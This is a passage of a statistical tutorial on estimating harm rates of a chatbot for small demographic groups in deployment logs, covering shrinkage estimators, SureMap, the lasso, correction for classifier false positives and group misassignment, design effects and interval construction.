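Wakefield's main example, lip cancer among men in 56 Scottish counties between 1975 and 1980, suggests that these choices matter less than the covariates. Sunlight is a risk factor, so the model used the share of the population working in farming, fishing or forestry as a covariate. A straight line on the logarithmic scale raised the estimates for all four counties with the highest share, 24%, which worried Wakefield because the line fitted badly there. A curve that flattened off gave more reasonable estimates, and with it the gamma and normal versions produced very similar results.

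The same thing could easily happen with deployment logs. Suppose harm rates rise steadily as users get younger and then level off among teenagers. A straight line fitted mostly to adults would overestimate the rate for 13-year-olds, and a group with 500 conversations has too little data to correct that error.

### Smoothing over neighbours

A regression can use only recorded traits. Places close together often have similar disease risks for reasons nobody has measured, so disease mappers shrink each place's estimated rate towards those of its neighbours. Clayton and Kaldor (1987) included a version of this method. Marshall (1991), in *Mapping Disease and Mortality Rates Using Empirical Bayes Estimators*, criticised methods that shrink every district towards one regional rate, because rearranging the districts on the map would not change the estimates.

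The standard model comes from Besag, York and Mollié in 1991. It adds two effects to the logarithm of each area's rate:

log(rate) = covariate terms + u + v

The v effects are independent, like the random effects above. The u effects follow what statisticians call a conditional autoregressive prior, which works as follows:

1. The analyst lists each area's neighbours, usually the areas that share a border with it.
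2. Given the u values everywhere else, an area's own u has a normal distribution centred on the average of its neighbours' values.
3. The variance of that distribution is s²/k, where k is the number of neighbours, so an area with many neighbours stays closer to their average.
4. The data determine s and the variance of v, and with them how much the map as a whole gets smoothed.

Ireland's cancer registry, the NCRI, uses this pair of effects for its maps. Leaving out v can make estimates badly wrong. MultiBUGS's *Conditional Autoregressive (CAR) models for disease mapping*, a worked example for a statistics program, fits the Scottish data with only u. Three island areas have no neighbours, so the program sets their u to zero. Without v, which would let each area's own case count influence its estimate, their estimates depend only on the national baseline and the share of outdoor workers. One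 of these areas had 13 cases where its population and age mix implied 4.4, but its fitted risk is almost exactly average.

Age bands form a simple map, a line on which each band borders the next. Spanish speakers aged 16 to 17 would have two neighbours, the Spanish speakers just younger and just older. Group B, at the young end of the line, would have only one. Its u therefore has twice the prior variance of a group in the middle, and its estimate borrows less from neighbouring groups. This is a drawback for a safety team, which is likely to care most about the youngest users.

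Smoothing across adjacent age bands also assumes that risk changes gradually with age. If a company applies stricter safeguards to users under 18, harm rates may jump at 18, and the model would understate the jump by pulling the rates on either side together. The analyst can prevent this by removing the link between the bands just below and just above 18.

Languages are harder to arrange by similarity. An analyst might treat Spanish and Portuguese as neighbours because they are related, or Spanish and English because the chatbot performs well in both, and the two choices would give different estimates. Wakefield explains that such choices are difficult even in geography, because location stands in for unobserved covariates and the analyst has to choose a definition of closeness that imitates their effect without knowing what they are.

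### Adding up the effects of traits

Groups defined by several traits can also be alike because they share some but not all of those traits. Epidemiologists who study how gender, ethnicity and income combine to affect health often use multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). This method gives each combination of traits its own random effect and fits two models.

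The first model contains only the random effects, and their variance measures how much groups differ overall. The second adds a term for each trait:

log-odds of harm = β₀ + (age term) + (language term) + (gender term) + u

The random effect u now covers only what the separate traits cannot explain, such as extra risk for Spanish-speaking girls beyond the risks of being young, being female and speaking Spanish. In a hypothetical example, if the variance of u falls from 0.40 to 0.06 between the two models, the separate traits account for 85% of the variance between groups.

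The second model shrinks each group towards the sum of its trait terms. Group B has only 500 conversations, but the model estimates its age term from all the teenagers in the logs and its language term from all the Spanish speakers. The model is weakest at estimating the interaction, which is the part of u specific to B. Only B's own conversations provide information about it, and they contain only two harms, so the estimate will be close to zero whether or not the interaction is real.

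The result also depends on whether the model adds its terms on the logarithmic scale or directly to the rate. On the logarithmic scale, the invented multipliers gave a target of 2.4 per 1,000. If the terms are added directly, being 13 to 15 adds 0.9 to the baseline of 0.6 and speaking Spanish adds 0.36, so the target is 1.86. With b at 2,500, B's estimate would then be 2.22 instead of 2.67.

### SureMap

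Khodak, Mackey and colleagues (2024), in *SureMap*, build the same additive structure into a prior for evaluating AI systems. They work on the plain scale, and treat each group's direct estimate as normally distributed around its true value with variance σ²/n, where σ² is the same for all groups. In a version with language and age, the true value is

τ₀ζ₀ + τ_language ζ_language + τ_age ζ_age + τ_both ζ_group

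Each ζ is a standard normal random number. All groups share the first, groups with the same language share the second, groups of the same age share the third, and each group has its own value for the fourth. The τ values set how large each kind of effect tends to be.

This prior determines how strongly any two groups' true values go together. For each term, Khodak and colleagues construct a matrix of zeros and ones, with a row and a column for every group and a one wherever the two groups share the traits in question. The matrix for language, for example, has a one wherever both groups speak the same language. Multiplying each matrix by its τ² and adding them up gives the covariance matrix of the prior. Group B's row of that matrix contains these entries:

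| Group | Traits shared with B | Covariance with B |
|---|---|---|
| B itself | Language and age | τ₀² + τ_language² + τ_age² + τ_both² |
| Spanish-speaking adults | Language | τ₀² + τ_language² |
| English speakers aged 13 to 15 | Age | τ₀² + τ_age² |
| English-speaking adults | None | τ₀² |

The final estimates are the most probable true values given this prior and the data. The τ values decide which other groups B borrows from. To see how, suppose that the other three groups in the table are so large that their rates are known, that the prior leaves the overall level open and that language and age have equal variances. The invented rates are 0.96 per 1,000 for Spanish-speaking adults, 1.5 for English-speaking teenagers and 0.6 for English-speaking adults. B's target is then a weighted sum of the three:

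| Variance of each trait effect | Weight on Spanish-speaking adults | Weight on English-speaking teenagers | Weight on English-speaking adults | Target for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.02 |
| Equal to the interaction's | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 1.36 |
| Four times the interaction's | 0.82 | 0.82 | −0.64 | 1.63 |
| No interaction at all | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.86 |

The target is the plain average of the other groups when traits have no effect, and the additive prediction of 1.86 when there is no interaction. The method also covers everything in between. The additive prior has only eight τ values, while an unstructured covariance matrix for the 60 groups formed by five languages, six age bands and two genders would have 1,830 separate entries.

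SureMap chooses the τ values with Stein's unbiased risk estimate, which gives the method its name. An analyst would like to pick the τ values with the smallest squared error, but cannot calculate the error without knowing the true rates. Stein found a formula that uses only the data and has the right value on average:

sum of (n/σ²) × (estimate − direct estimate)² + 2 × (sum of sensitivities) − (number of groups)

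A group's sensitivity is how much its estimate would change if its direct estimate rose by one unit. Minimising the squared distances alone would lead to no shrinkage, because the distances are zero when every group keeps its direct estimate. The sensitivities correct for this by penalising estimates that move with the noise in their own direct estimates.

We can check the formula on the simplest case, Section 2's example of many groups of 500 conversations. The direct estimates there had a variance of 1.92, of which 1.6 came from chance. If every group's own data get weight w and the overall mean gets the rest, the risk estimate per group is (1 − w)² × 1.92/1.6 + 2w − 1. This is lowest at w = 1/6, the same 17% that the method of moments gave. SureMap minimises the risk estimate over all the τ values at once, using a standard optimisation program. It does not need to set any data aside for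 tuning, which helps when a group has only two recorded harms.

Rare harms strain the method's assumptions. Like the James-Stein theorem, it assumes normal data. The negative weights in the table can also produce a target below zero when English-speaking adults have the highest rate. The shared σ² avoids the problem with groups that have no recorded harms, but the variance of a rare count grows with its rate. A group with a true rate of 2.4 has three times the variance of a group of the same size with a rate of 0.8, so the method will tend to give high direct estimates too much weight. The risk estimate also multiplies each squared error by the group's size, so the same error counts a hundred times as much in Group C as in Group B. Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage biases the results towards smaller differences between groups, which could make a system look fairer than it is.

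The method can also borrow from other data sets. Khodak and colleagues consider several clients who use the same AI model, each with its own users, and use the data from all of them to set each group's starting target. The clients need to share only group averages, group sizes and an estimate of σ², not conversations. For harm rates, the other data sets might come from a company's other products built on the same model.

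### Penalised regression

Herlihy and colleagues derive a similar estimator in a different way. They fit a regression that has more coefficients than there are groups to the direct estimates. In their example on hospital patients with diabetes, 32 combinations of race, age and gender produce 42 indicator variables, one for each group and one for each of the ten trait values. They also include explanatory features, which are group averages of other facts, such as the number of earlier hospital visits.

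Ordinary regression would reproduce the direct estimates exactly, because every group has an indicator of its own. Herlihy and colleagues therefore use the lasso, a form of regression that charges for large coefficients. It minimises

sum of (prediction − direct estimate)²/ψ + λ × (sum of the absolute values of the coefficients)

At λ = 0, the model returns the direct estimates. As λ grows, the coefficients shrink until every group gets the same weighted average. In between, a trait effect that many groups share adds little penalty relative to the improvement in fit, since one coefficient improves the fit for all of them, while the penalty on a group's own indicator can be offset only by a better fit to that group's data.

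The lasso treats unusual groups differently from the methods above. A normal or gamma prior with fixed parameters moves each group a fixed fraction of the way to its target, but the lasso moves it a fixed distance. If the trait coefficients are held fixed, that distance is λψ/2, and any group within that distance of its target moves all the way to it. Take groups of 500 conversations with a target of 2.4 per 1,000, sampling variance of 1.6 and λ = 2. Group B's direct estimate of 4.0 is 1.6 above the target, so its final estimate is 2.4 and its two harms have no direct influence on it. A group with six harms, or 12 per 1,000, comes down only to 10.4, whereas the gamma-Poisson formula would bring it down to 4.0. Khodak and colleagues describe the two approaches as counterparts, with a normal prior in SureMap and a Laplace prior, which has a sharper peak and longer tails, in the lasso. The longer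 tail is attractive to a safety team that fears missing a group with a very high harm rate, although six harms can also come from chance or from one heavy user.

Herlihy and colleagues choose λ by cross-validation. They split the data into ten parts, fit the model to nine, check its predictions on the tenth, and repeat this for each part. This works when outcomes are common. But a hundred groups of 500 conversations with an average of 0.8 harms per 1,000 yield only about 40 harms, or about four in each part, so the chosen λ will depend a good deal on how the data is split.

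### Covariates that logs can supply

All of these methods need covariates that predict harm, and logs contain many candidates. Every conversation record can include the language, length, time of day and product used, and the account may include an age band or country. A language model can also label the topic and whether the user seems distressed or is asking for advice.

A small group's covariates are much easier to measure than its harm rate. If 30% of a group's 500 conversations concern relationships, the margin of error on that share is about four percentage points. The same 500 conversations provide almost no information about the rate of a harm that occurs once in a thousand. *Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2023) proposes borrowing from outside data that record covariates and group membership but no outcomes. A survey of what different people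 use chatbots for might provide such data.

The best covariates may be counts of more common events that are closely related to the harm. Fay describes how later work on crime rates in US states combined a victim survey with police statistics, even though the police figures have gaps and exclude unreported crimes. A biased measure can still be useful if the bias is similar everywhere, because the regression rescales it. For chatbots, user complaints, automated safety flags and milder grades of the same harm could serve the same purpose. The National Research Council's account includes a version of the Fay-Herriot model that estimates two related quantities together, which an analyst could use so that a group's moderate cases inform its estimate for severe ones.

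An estimate can also borrow from the group's own past data. The crime estimates use Rao and Yu's 1994 model, in which each state has a lasting effect and another that fades from year to year. Fay cautions that the relation between covariates and outcomes can change over time. In deployment logs, a new version of the AI model could change that relation suddenly.

The number of harms limits how many covariates an analyst can use. Forty harms might support a regression with two or three covariates, but with ten covariates, the coefficients would mostly reflect chance, and so would the small groups' targets, which are calculated from those coefficients.

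### Topic mix and what the estimate means

Topic needs special care because harm rates can differ as much between topics as they did in the Claude data. Epidemiologists have the same problem with age, since a town full of pensioners will have more cancer than a university town. Wakefield describes their usual solution, which is to calculate how many cases each place would have if every age group in it had the standard risk, then compare that with the actual number.

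The same calculation works for topics. Take two invented groups with 1,000 conversations and 25 harmful ones each, and assume rates of 8% for relationships and 0.5% for software:

| | Relationship conversations | Software conversations | Expected harms | Actual harms | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 600 | 400 | 50 | 25 | 0.5 |
| Second group | 100 | 900 | 12.5 | 25 | 2.0 |

Both groups have a harm rate of 2.5%, but the first has half as many harms as its topics would predict, and the second has twice as many. The harm rate measures how often a group is harmed, while the ratio of actual to predicted harms adjusts for what the group uses the model for. A company would want the rate when deciding which users need more protection, and the ratio if it suspects its model serves some users worse than others.

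A regression with topic mix among its covariates can answer both questions, but they are easy to confuse. The group's final estimate is still a harm rate. The coefficients for age and language, however, now compare groups with the same mix of topics, and the random effect measures how far a group departs from what its topics and traits predict. A small coefficient for teenagers therefore doesn't show that teenagers are rarely harmed, because they may spend more time on the topics where harm is common.

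Adjusting for topic can also hide part of the harm. If a chatbot draws lonely teenagers into more and more conversations about romance, the change in topic is one of the ways it harms them, but the adjustment removes that effect from the ratio. Similarly, Herlihy and colleagues write that if poor audio quality explains why a speech recognition system makes more errors for some groups, knowing this might help engineers find a remedy but does not lessen the harm.

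## Errors in harm labels and group membership

The estimates so far rely on the harm counts being correct. In practice, a language model produces the labels, a company often has to guess who belongs to which group, and one person may account for many conversations. Shrinkage reduces chance error because chance errors differ from group to group and largely cancel when an analyst combines the groups. A labelling error that raises every group's count doesn't cancel, so it stays in the pooled rate. A labelling error that raises only some groups' counts affects the estimates in the same way as a real difference in harm.

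### False alarms when harm is rare

A classifier's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, and its specificity is one minus that rate. Together they determine how many flags a group gets:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the true harm rate is 0.1%, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Out of 100,000 conversations, 100 are harmful, and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags about 500 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The flagged rate is then 0.59%, and only 15% of the flagged conversations are harmful. OpenAI makes the same point about its own monitoring, noting that even a highly accurate test for a disease affecting one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

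Comparisons between groups suffer too, as three invented groups show:

| | True rate | False-positive rate | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.59% | 15% |
| Second group | 0.1% | 1% | 1.09% | 8% |
| Third group | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.68% | 27% |

The second group, whose dialect or language the classifier handles badly, appears to be harmed almost twice as often as the first, although their true rates are equal. The third group is harmed twice as often as the first, but its flagged rate is only slightly higher. A safety team that relied on flags would investigate the second group instead of the third.

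Shrinkage doesn't fix this. Suppose half of all groups are like the first and half like the second, with 2,000 conversations each. The method of moments treats the difference in false alarms as a difference in harm and sets b at about 1,350, which gives each group's own data 60% of the weight. The estimates average 0.69% for groups like the first and 0.99% for groups like the second. False alarms in the second kind of group raise the estimates for the first kind, and both estimates are still far above the true 0.1%. With more conversations, they would move back toward 0.59% and 1.09%.

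A regression on covariates can pass label errors on to some groups more than others. If the classifier often flags harmless Spanish text, these false alarms will inflate the language coefficient and raise the synthetic estimate for every Spanish-speaking group, including those with no flags.

The seriousness of the problem depends on how strict the classifier is. Sharma and colleagues reported a flagged rate of 0.076% for severe reality distortion potential. The false-positive rate cannot be much higher than the flagged rate, so it was at most about 0.076%. But even a false-positive rate of 0.038% would make half of those flags false.

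In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label chat messages for 28 kinds of behaviour. They checked 280 randomly chosen messages, each for one behaviour. The model had flagged 49 of these, and a majority of human raters disagreed with 30 of those flags. For suicidal thoughts, the team counted only messages that the model scored at nine or more out of ten. Two of the researchers then read all 81 flagged messages and confirmed 69. A stricter threshold also makes the model miss more real cases.

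### Evidence that errors differ between groups

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five openly available moderation systems on sentences in eleven languages. Some sentences expressed hatred without slurs or insults, while others were harmless but resembled hate speech, for example because they quoted it to object to it. One of the stronger systems, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, missed 9% of the hateful sentences in English, 63% in Arabic and 77% in Hindi written in Latin letters. A classifier with those miss rates, applied to deployment logs, would detect harms at about four times the rate among people writing in English as among people writing Hindi in Latin letters, even if the true rates were equal.

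The same system flagged 20% to 31% of the harmless sentences, with the lowest rate in Hindi. A company that checked only for false alarms would have concluded that Hindi speakers were the best served. These rates are far higher than ordinary traffic would produce, because the sentences are deliberately difficult and the system's designers built it to screen chatbot requests, not hate speech. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system's true error rate were 10% in each of ten languages, chance would still produce an average gap of 9 percentage points between the best and worst languages in tests with 100 sentences per language. That is much too small to explain the difference between 9% and 77%.

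A classifier's error rates can also differ between dialects of one language. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) had GPT-5.4 rewrite 2,400 harmless image-generation prompts in five dialects of English. A filter called NSFW-T flagged 15.6% of the standard American versions, 32.4% of the African American versions and 43.8% of the Chicano versions, but only 8.0% of the Jamaican versions. Random typing errors that altered the text to a similar degree did not have the same effect, so the filter was reacting to the dialects themselves. OpenAI's moderation tool erred in the other direction, catching 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard English but 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. Dialect written by a language model may differ from real speech, but the results suggest that a company has to measure which way its classifier errs for each group.

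A test by several governments' AI institutes is closer to grading deployment logs. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, compared a model's grades with human ones for chatbot replies in ten languages. The grades differed on more than 5% of replies in six languages, including 15.0% in Telugu and 18.9% in Japanese. The most common cause was the model accepting replies that opened with a warning but then gave harmful content. Different people reviewed each language, so some of the variation between languages may come from the reviewers.

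Evidence about whose opinions the labels reflect is more mixed. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (*LLM-as-a-Demographic*, 2026) had 23 open models rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, and the ratings matched those of White and college-educated people best. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) reports that a model predicted safety ratings less accurately for narrower groups. But *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found no clear bias towards any gender, racial or educational group. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) ran 21 tests for differences in error between groups, and none remained significant after correction for multiple testing.

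These four studies compare groups of people who rate a text, whereas the groups in deployment logs are the people who write it, so the two negative results don't contradict the findings on language and dialect. They matter more for harms on which reasonable people disagree. Sensitivity and specificity have a clear meaning only when there is a correct label, and even the clinicians OpenAI asked to judge replies to distressed users agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

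### Correcting the counts

The Rogan-Gladen formula, published in 1978, recovers the true rate from the flagged rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for language models that grade text, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by solving the equation above for the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate)/(sensitivity − false-positive rate)

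For the first invented group, this gives (0.59% − 0.5%)/(90% − 0.5%), or 0.1%, which is the correct rate. The second group's estimate is also 0.1% if the analyst uses that group's own false-positive rate of 1%. But if the analyst uses the first group's 0.5% for both, the second group's estimate is 0.66%. The correction then increases the ratio of the second group's apparent harm rate to the first's from almost two to more than six.

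Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in comparisons between AI models. When the grader's accuracy differed from model to model, applying the same correction to every model could make the comparison less accurate than applying none. On one set of biology questions, the shared correction put the two models in the wrong order with high confidence.

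Each group therefore needs its own false-positive rate. To estimate a rate of 0.5% to within 0.05 percentage points, which is half the true harm rate in the example, people would have to review about 76,000 harmless conversations, more than a small group has. With too few labels, corrected rates can fall below zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), this happened to three of the four corrected rates when specificity was estimated from only three labels.

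Negative estimates can occur even when the analyst knows the error rates exactly. Among 2,000 conversations from the first group, the classifier will raise about twelve flags, ten of them false. The correction always subtracts ten, so the estimate is negative when there are fewer than ten flags, which happens about one time in four. The typical error of the corrected rate is 0.19 percentage points, almost twice the true rate, compared with 0.07 if the labels were perfect. An analyst who shrinks corrected rates has to allow for this extra noise, or the shrinkage formula will give each group's own data too much weight.

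Correcting the flag rate is also difficult when a classifier misses most harms. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an automatic checker that caught about a fifth of the defects in an AI agent's conversations. In one data set the checker flagged nothing, so the formula had no flags to scale up. The paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is weak evidence about the true rate.

People can also review conversations directly. If privacy rules allow it, reading all twelve flagged conversations in the example would quickly remove the false alarms. The harms that the classifier missed are much harder to find, because only about one unflagged conversation in 10,000 contains one. A reviewer who reads 500 of the 1,988 unflagged conversations will almost certainly find none. If the reviewer finds one, it counts as about four, because the reviewer read about a quarter of the unflagged conversations.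 Adding those four to two confirmed harms would triple the estimate from 0.1% to 0.3%.

A more practical plan is to combine reviews of unflagged conversations from groups that the classifier probably treats alike, such as all speakers of one language. Like the empirical Bayes estimates, this borrows information across groups, and it works only if their miss rates are similar.

Prediction-powered inference combines human and model labels without needing to know the sensitivity or specificity. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the basic estimate as

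(average model label over all conversations) + (average of human label minus model label over the reviewed ones)

Labels are 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. If the reviewed conversations are a random sample of the group, the second term removes the classifier's bias on average, whatever its cause. With few reviews, the estimate varies widely from sample to sample. Suppose people review 200 conversations from the first group and find no missed harms. The estimate is 0.59% if they find no false alarms, 0.09% with one and −0.41% with two.

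A refined version, PPI++, gives the model's labels less weight when they are less informative. Chen and colleagues show that, with plenty of model-labelled data, it reduces the number of human labels needed by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between human and model labels. In the example, R² is only 14% because most flags are false. If a fifth of conversations were harmful, the same classifier would reduce the number needed by about 85%.

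Reviewers can also focus on the conversations where the model's label is least certain. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) choose items this way, one at a time, and weight each correction by the inverse of the item's chance of selection, which keeps the estimate unbiased. This weighting can be a problem for rare harms. If the classifier scores a harmful conversation as clearly safe, reviewers are unlikely to select it, but if they do, its large weight can change the estimate dramatically. Wu and colleagues also added a correction because their basic variance formula sometimes produced intervals that were too narrow when there were few labels.

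### Who belongs to the group

Companies may assign users to demographic groups by asking for their age or gender, inferring gender or ethnicity from names, or using a model to predict age from behaviour, such as the topics a user raises. Each method puts some people in the wrong group. For example, a 13-year-old can claim to be 18, and many names are common in more than one ethnic group.

Suppose teenagers have 3 harms per 1,000 conversations and adults have 1. An age predictor correctly assigns 80% of teenagers' conversations and wrongly assigns 5% of adults' conversations to the teenage group. If teenagers produce 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, the group labelled "teenage" contains 8,000 conversations from teenagers and 4,500 from adults. Its harm rate is (8,000 × 3 + 4,500 × 1)/12,500, or 2.28 per 1,000. The table adds the result if teenagers produce only 1% of conversations:

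| Teenagers' share of all conversations | Share of the "teenage" group that is really teenage | Rate in the "teenage" group (per 1,000) | Rate in the "adult" group (per 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 2.28 | 1.05 |
| 1% | 14% | 1.28 | 1.00 |

With the smaller share, a threefold difference in harm almost disappears before any shrinkage. The reason is the same as for false alarms. When a group is rare, even a small error rate among everyone else brings in more outsiders than there are real members. More data will not restore the difference, and shrinkage narrows it further because the observed rates vary less between groups than the true rates do.

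This calculation assumes that misassigned users are typical of their true group. If the age predictor uses talk of loneliness as evidence of youth, it will misclassify lonely adults as teenagers. Those adults may have a higher harm rate than either group overall.

An experiment can avoid errors in group membership by assigning the group. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI experiment that did this with names. The researchers took the first messages of real chats and had the chatbot answer each one several times, changing only the user name it had on record. The names were typical of women or men, or of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White people. For the request "5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, the mix of education and engineering projects differed between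 the names Ashley and Anthony.

A language model then compared pairs of replies and decided whether giving, for example, one to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype. Replies vary by chance, so some pairs will fit a stereotype even if the name has no effect. If a woman's name and a man's name each got education projects half the time, a quarter of pairs would match the stereotype and a quarter would reverse it. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the reverse rate from the stereotype rate, which gives zero in this case.

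In one study, the rating model was at first told which reply had gone to which group. It then called almost any difference a harmful stereotype, often even after the groups were swapped. Hiding the groups solved this, and each pair was also shown in both orders. Occhipinti and colleagues found a related problem when they asked models to rate texts as a member of a particular group would. Among models trained to follow instructions, this made the ratings match those of Black annotators less well on average.

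According to OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* (2024), names led to harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases overall, and in up to about 1% in some domains with older models. The rating model agreed with human raters more than 90% of the time on gender but less often on race and ethnicity, where it also found fewer harmful stereotypes. The lower rate for race and ethnicity may therefore be partly due to stereotypes the rating model missed.

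The design has two advantages over counting harms in logs. Both groups send the same requests, so differences in topic cannot explain the result. The researchers can also replay any request under any name, so a group's size doesn't limit the amount of data. But the study measures only how the chatbot responds to a name. It leaves out differences in what people ask, how they write and how vulnerable they are, as well as everything after the first message. ChatGPT had access to a name in only about 15% of chats at the time. A group could therefore show no name effect and still have a high harm rate.

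### One user, many conversations

Correct labels and groups still leave the problem of repeated use. Two conversations from the same person are more alike than two from strangers, so the second adds less information. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of conversations per user, and ρ is the correlation between two conversations by the same user in whether harm occurs. Dividing the number of conversations by the design effect gives the number of independent conversations that would be equally informative. For a group with 2,000 conversations:

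| Users | Conversations per user (m) | ρ | Design effect | Equivalent independent conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5 | 0.05 | 1.2 | 1,667 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.05 | 1.95 | 1,026 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.3 | 6.7 | 299 |

The loss is greater when some users contribute many more conversations than others. The analyst can allow for this by replacing m with the sum of each user's squared conversation count, divided by the total number of conversations.

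The chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied are an extreme case. They contain 391,562 messages from only 19 people, one of whom accounts for 121,415 messages, or 31%. The adjusted m, counting messages instead of conversations, is about 60,400. Even if ρ were only 0.01, the design effect would be about 605, and the logs would provide as much information about a rate as about 650 independent messages. To account for this, Moore and colleagues averaged rates across participants and clustered standard errors by participant. They recruited people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, so their rates don't apply to ordinary users.

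A small group has too little data to estimate its own ρ, so an analyst would have to estimate it from all the groups together. A rough adjustment is to divide both the conversations and the harms by the design effect before shrinking. With a design effect of 2, Group B's two harms in 500 conversations count as one in 250, and its estimate under the original prior falls from 1.33 to 1.09 per 1,000. Instead of counting affected users, an analyst can keep one randomly chosen conversation per user, which discards data but makes the remaining conversations much closer to independent.

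False alarms cluster by user too. Someone who writes horror stories with a chatbot every evening may trigger the same mistaken flag dozens of times. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) deals with a similar problem in reviews of scientific papers, where several pairs of comments concern the same paper. It resamples whole papers with replacement, draws new values for the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, applies the Rogan-Gladen formula, and repeats this 10,000 times. An analyst of deployment logs could resample whole users in the same way. The spread of the results would then reflect uncertainty from both the error rates and the small number of users behind the flags.

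## Intervals, rankings and alarm thresholds

A safety team can use a group's posterior, the gamma distribution whose mean is the shrinkage estimate, to judge how high the true harm rate could plausibly be and whether the group needs attention. The estimate alone, such as 1.33 harms per 1,000 conversations, is not enough for either judgment. The examples below assume correct harm labels and independent conversations.

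### Limits and probabilities for one group

Group A recorded no harms in 500 conversations. With the invented prior of a = 2 and b = 2,500, its posterior is a gamma distribution with shape 2 and rate 3,000. The probability that A's true rate exceeds r is then

e^(−3,000r) × (1 + 3,000r)

The posterior probability that the harm rate exceeds r is 5% when 3,000r is 4.74, so the 95% upper limit is 4.74/3,000, or 1.58 per 1,000. Without the prior, the limit is 6 per 1,000, because the chance of seeing no harms in 500 conversations is about e^(−500r), which falls to 5% when 500r is 3. When no harms are seen, dividing three by the number of conversations to get this limit is known as the rule of three.

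Most of the difference comes from the other groups. For a new group with no data, the prior gives an upper limit of 4.74/2,500, or 1.90 per 1,000, and A's 500 harmless conversations lower it only to 1.58. A company that cited the 1.58 as proof of A's safety would be relying mostly on data from other groups.

Group B recorded two harms in 500 conversations, so its posterior has shape 4. The probability that its true rate exceeds 2 per 1,000, where 3,000r is 6, is

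e^(−6) × (1 + 6 + 6²/2 + 6³/6) = e^(−6) × 61 = 15%

This is called an exceedance probability. It was 4% under the prior, and observing two harms nearly quadruples it. B's 95% interval runs from 0.36 to 2.92 per 1,000, compared with 0.48 to 14.4 from its own data alone.

### When the prior is itself an estimate

These calculations treat a and b as known. The table repeats them for the three values of b used earlier, with the prior mean still at 0.8 per 1,000:

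| b | A's 95% upper limit (per 1,000) | Probability that B exceeds 2 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.73 | 38% |
| 2,500 | 1.58 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 1.25 | 0.3% |

B's shrinkage estimate changes only by a factor of two over this range, but its exceedance probability changes by a factor of more than a hundred. An interval that ignores this uncertainty is too narrow. *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals* (Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller, 2020) measured the effect in simulations with 595 units. The 95% intervals contained the true value at least 94.3% of the time when the analyst knew how widely the true values varied, but as little as 85.7% of the time when the analyst had to estimate that variation.

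One remedy comes from Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*. For normal data and groups of equal size, it adds a second term to the variance used for the interval:

wψ + 2(1 − w)² × (direct estimate − target)²/(number of groups − 2)

As before, w is the weight on the group's own data and ψ is its sampling variance. The extra term is largest for groups far from the target, because an error in w moves their estimates most. For a group like B, the half-width of the interval rises from 1.0 per 1,000 to about 1.3 if there are 100 groups, and to about 2.0 if there are 20. These figures are rough, because a count as small as B's two harms is far from normally distributed.

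A full Bayesian model instead puts a prior on a and b and averages the results over their plausible values. Suppose that, given the data, b has a 50% probability of being 2,500 and a 25% probability each of being 1,000 or 10,000. Group B's exceedance probability is then 17%, and its 95% upper limit is 2.95 per 1,000 instead of 2.58. With few groups, the results will depend noticeably on the analyst's prior for b.

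Neither remedy helps if the true rates don't follow a gamma distribution. Assuming the wrong distribution matters more for intervals than for estimates. Morris reports a theorem that the gamma-Poisson estimate has the same average squared error under every prior with a given mean and variance. But for normal data, Armstrong and colleagues show that a standard 95% empirical Bayes interval can cover as little as 74% of true values for some distributions of those values. They suggest a rule of thumb that coverage is less than five percentage points below 95% if the weight on a group's own data is at least 0.3. Groups A and B have a weight of 0.17, for which coverage could be as low as about 87%.

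Their robust interval keeps the shrinkage estimate at its centre but makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It works as follows:

1. The analyst estimates the variance of the true values around their targets and, in the standard version, how heavy the tails are.
2. A computer finds the distribution with those features that would make the interval fail most often.
3. It widens the interval until average coverage reaches 95% even under that distribution.

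For a group like B, the interval that uses the variance alone has a half-width of about 1.7 per 1,000, compared with 1.0 for the standard interval and 2.5 for one based only on the group's own data.

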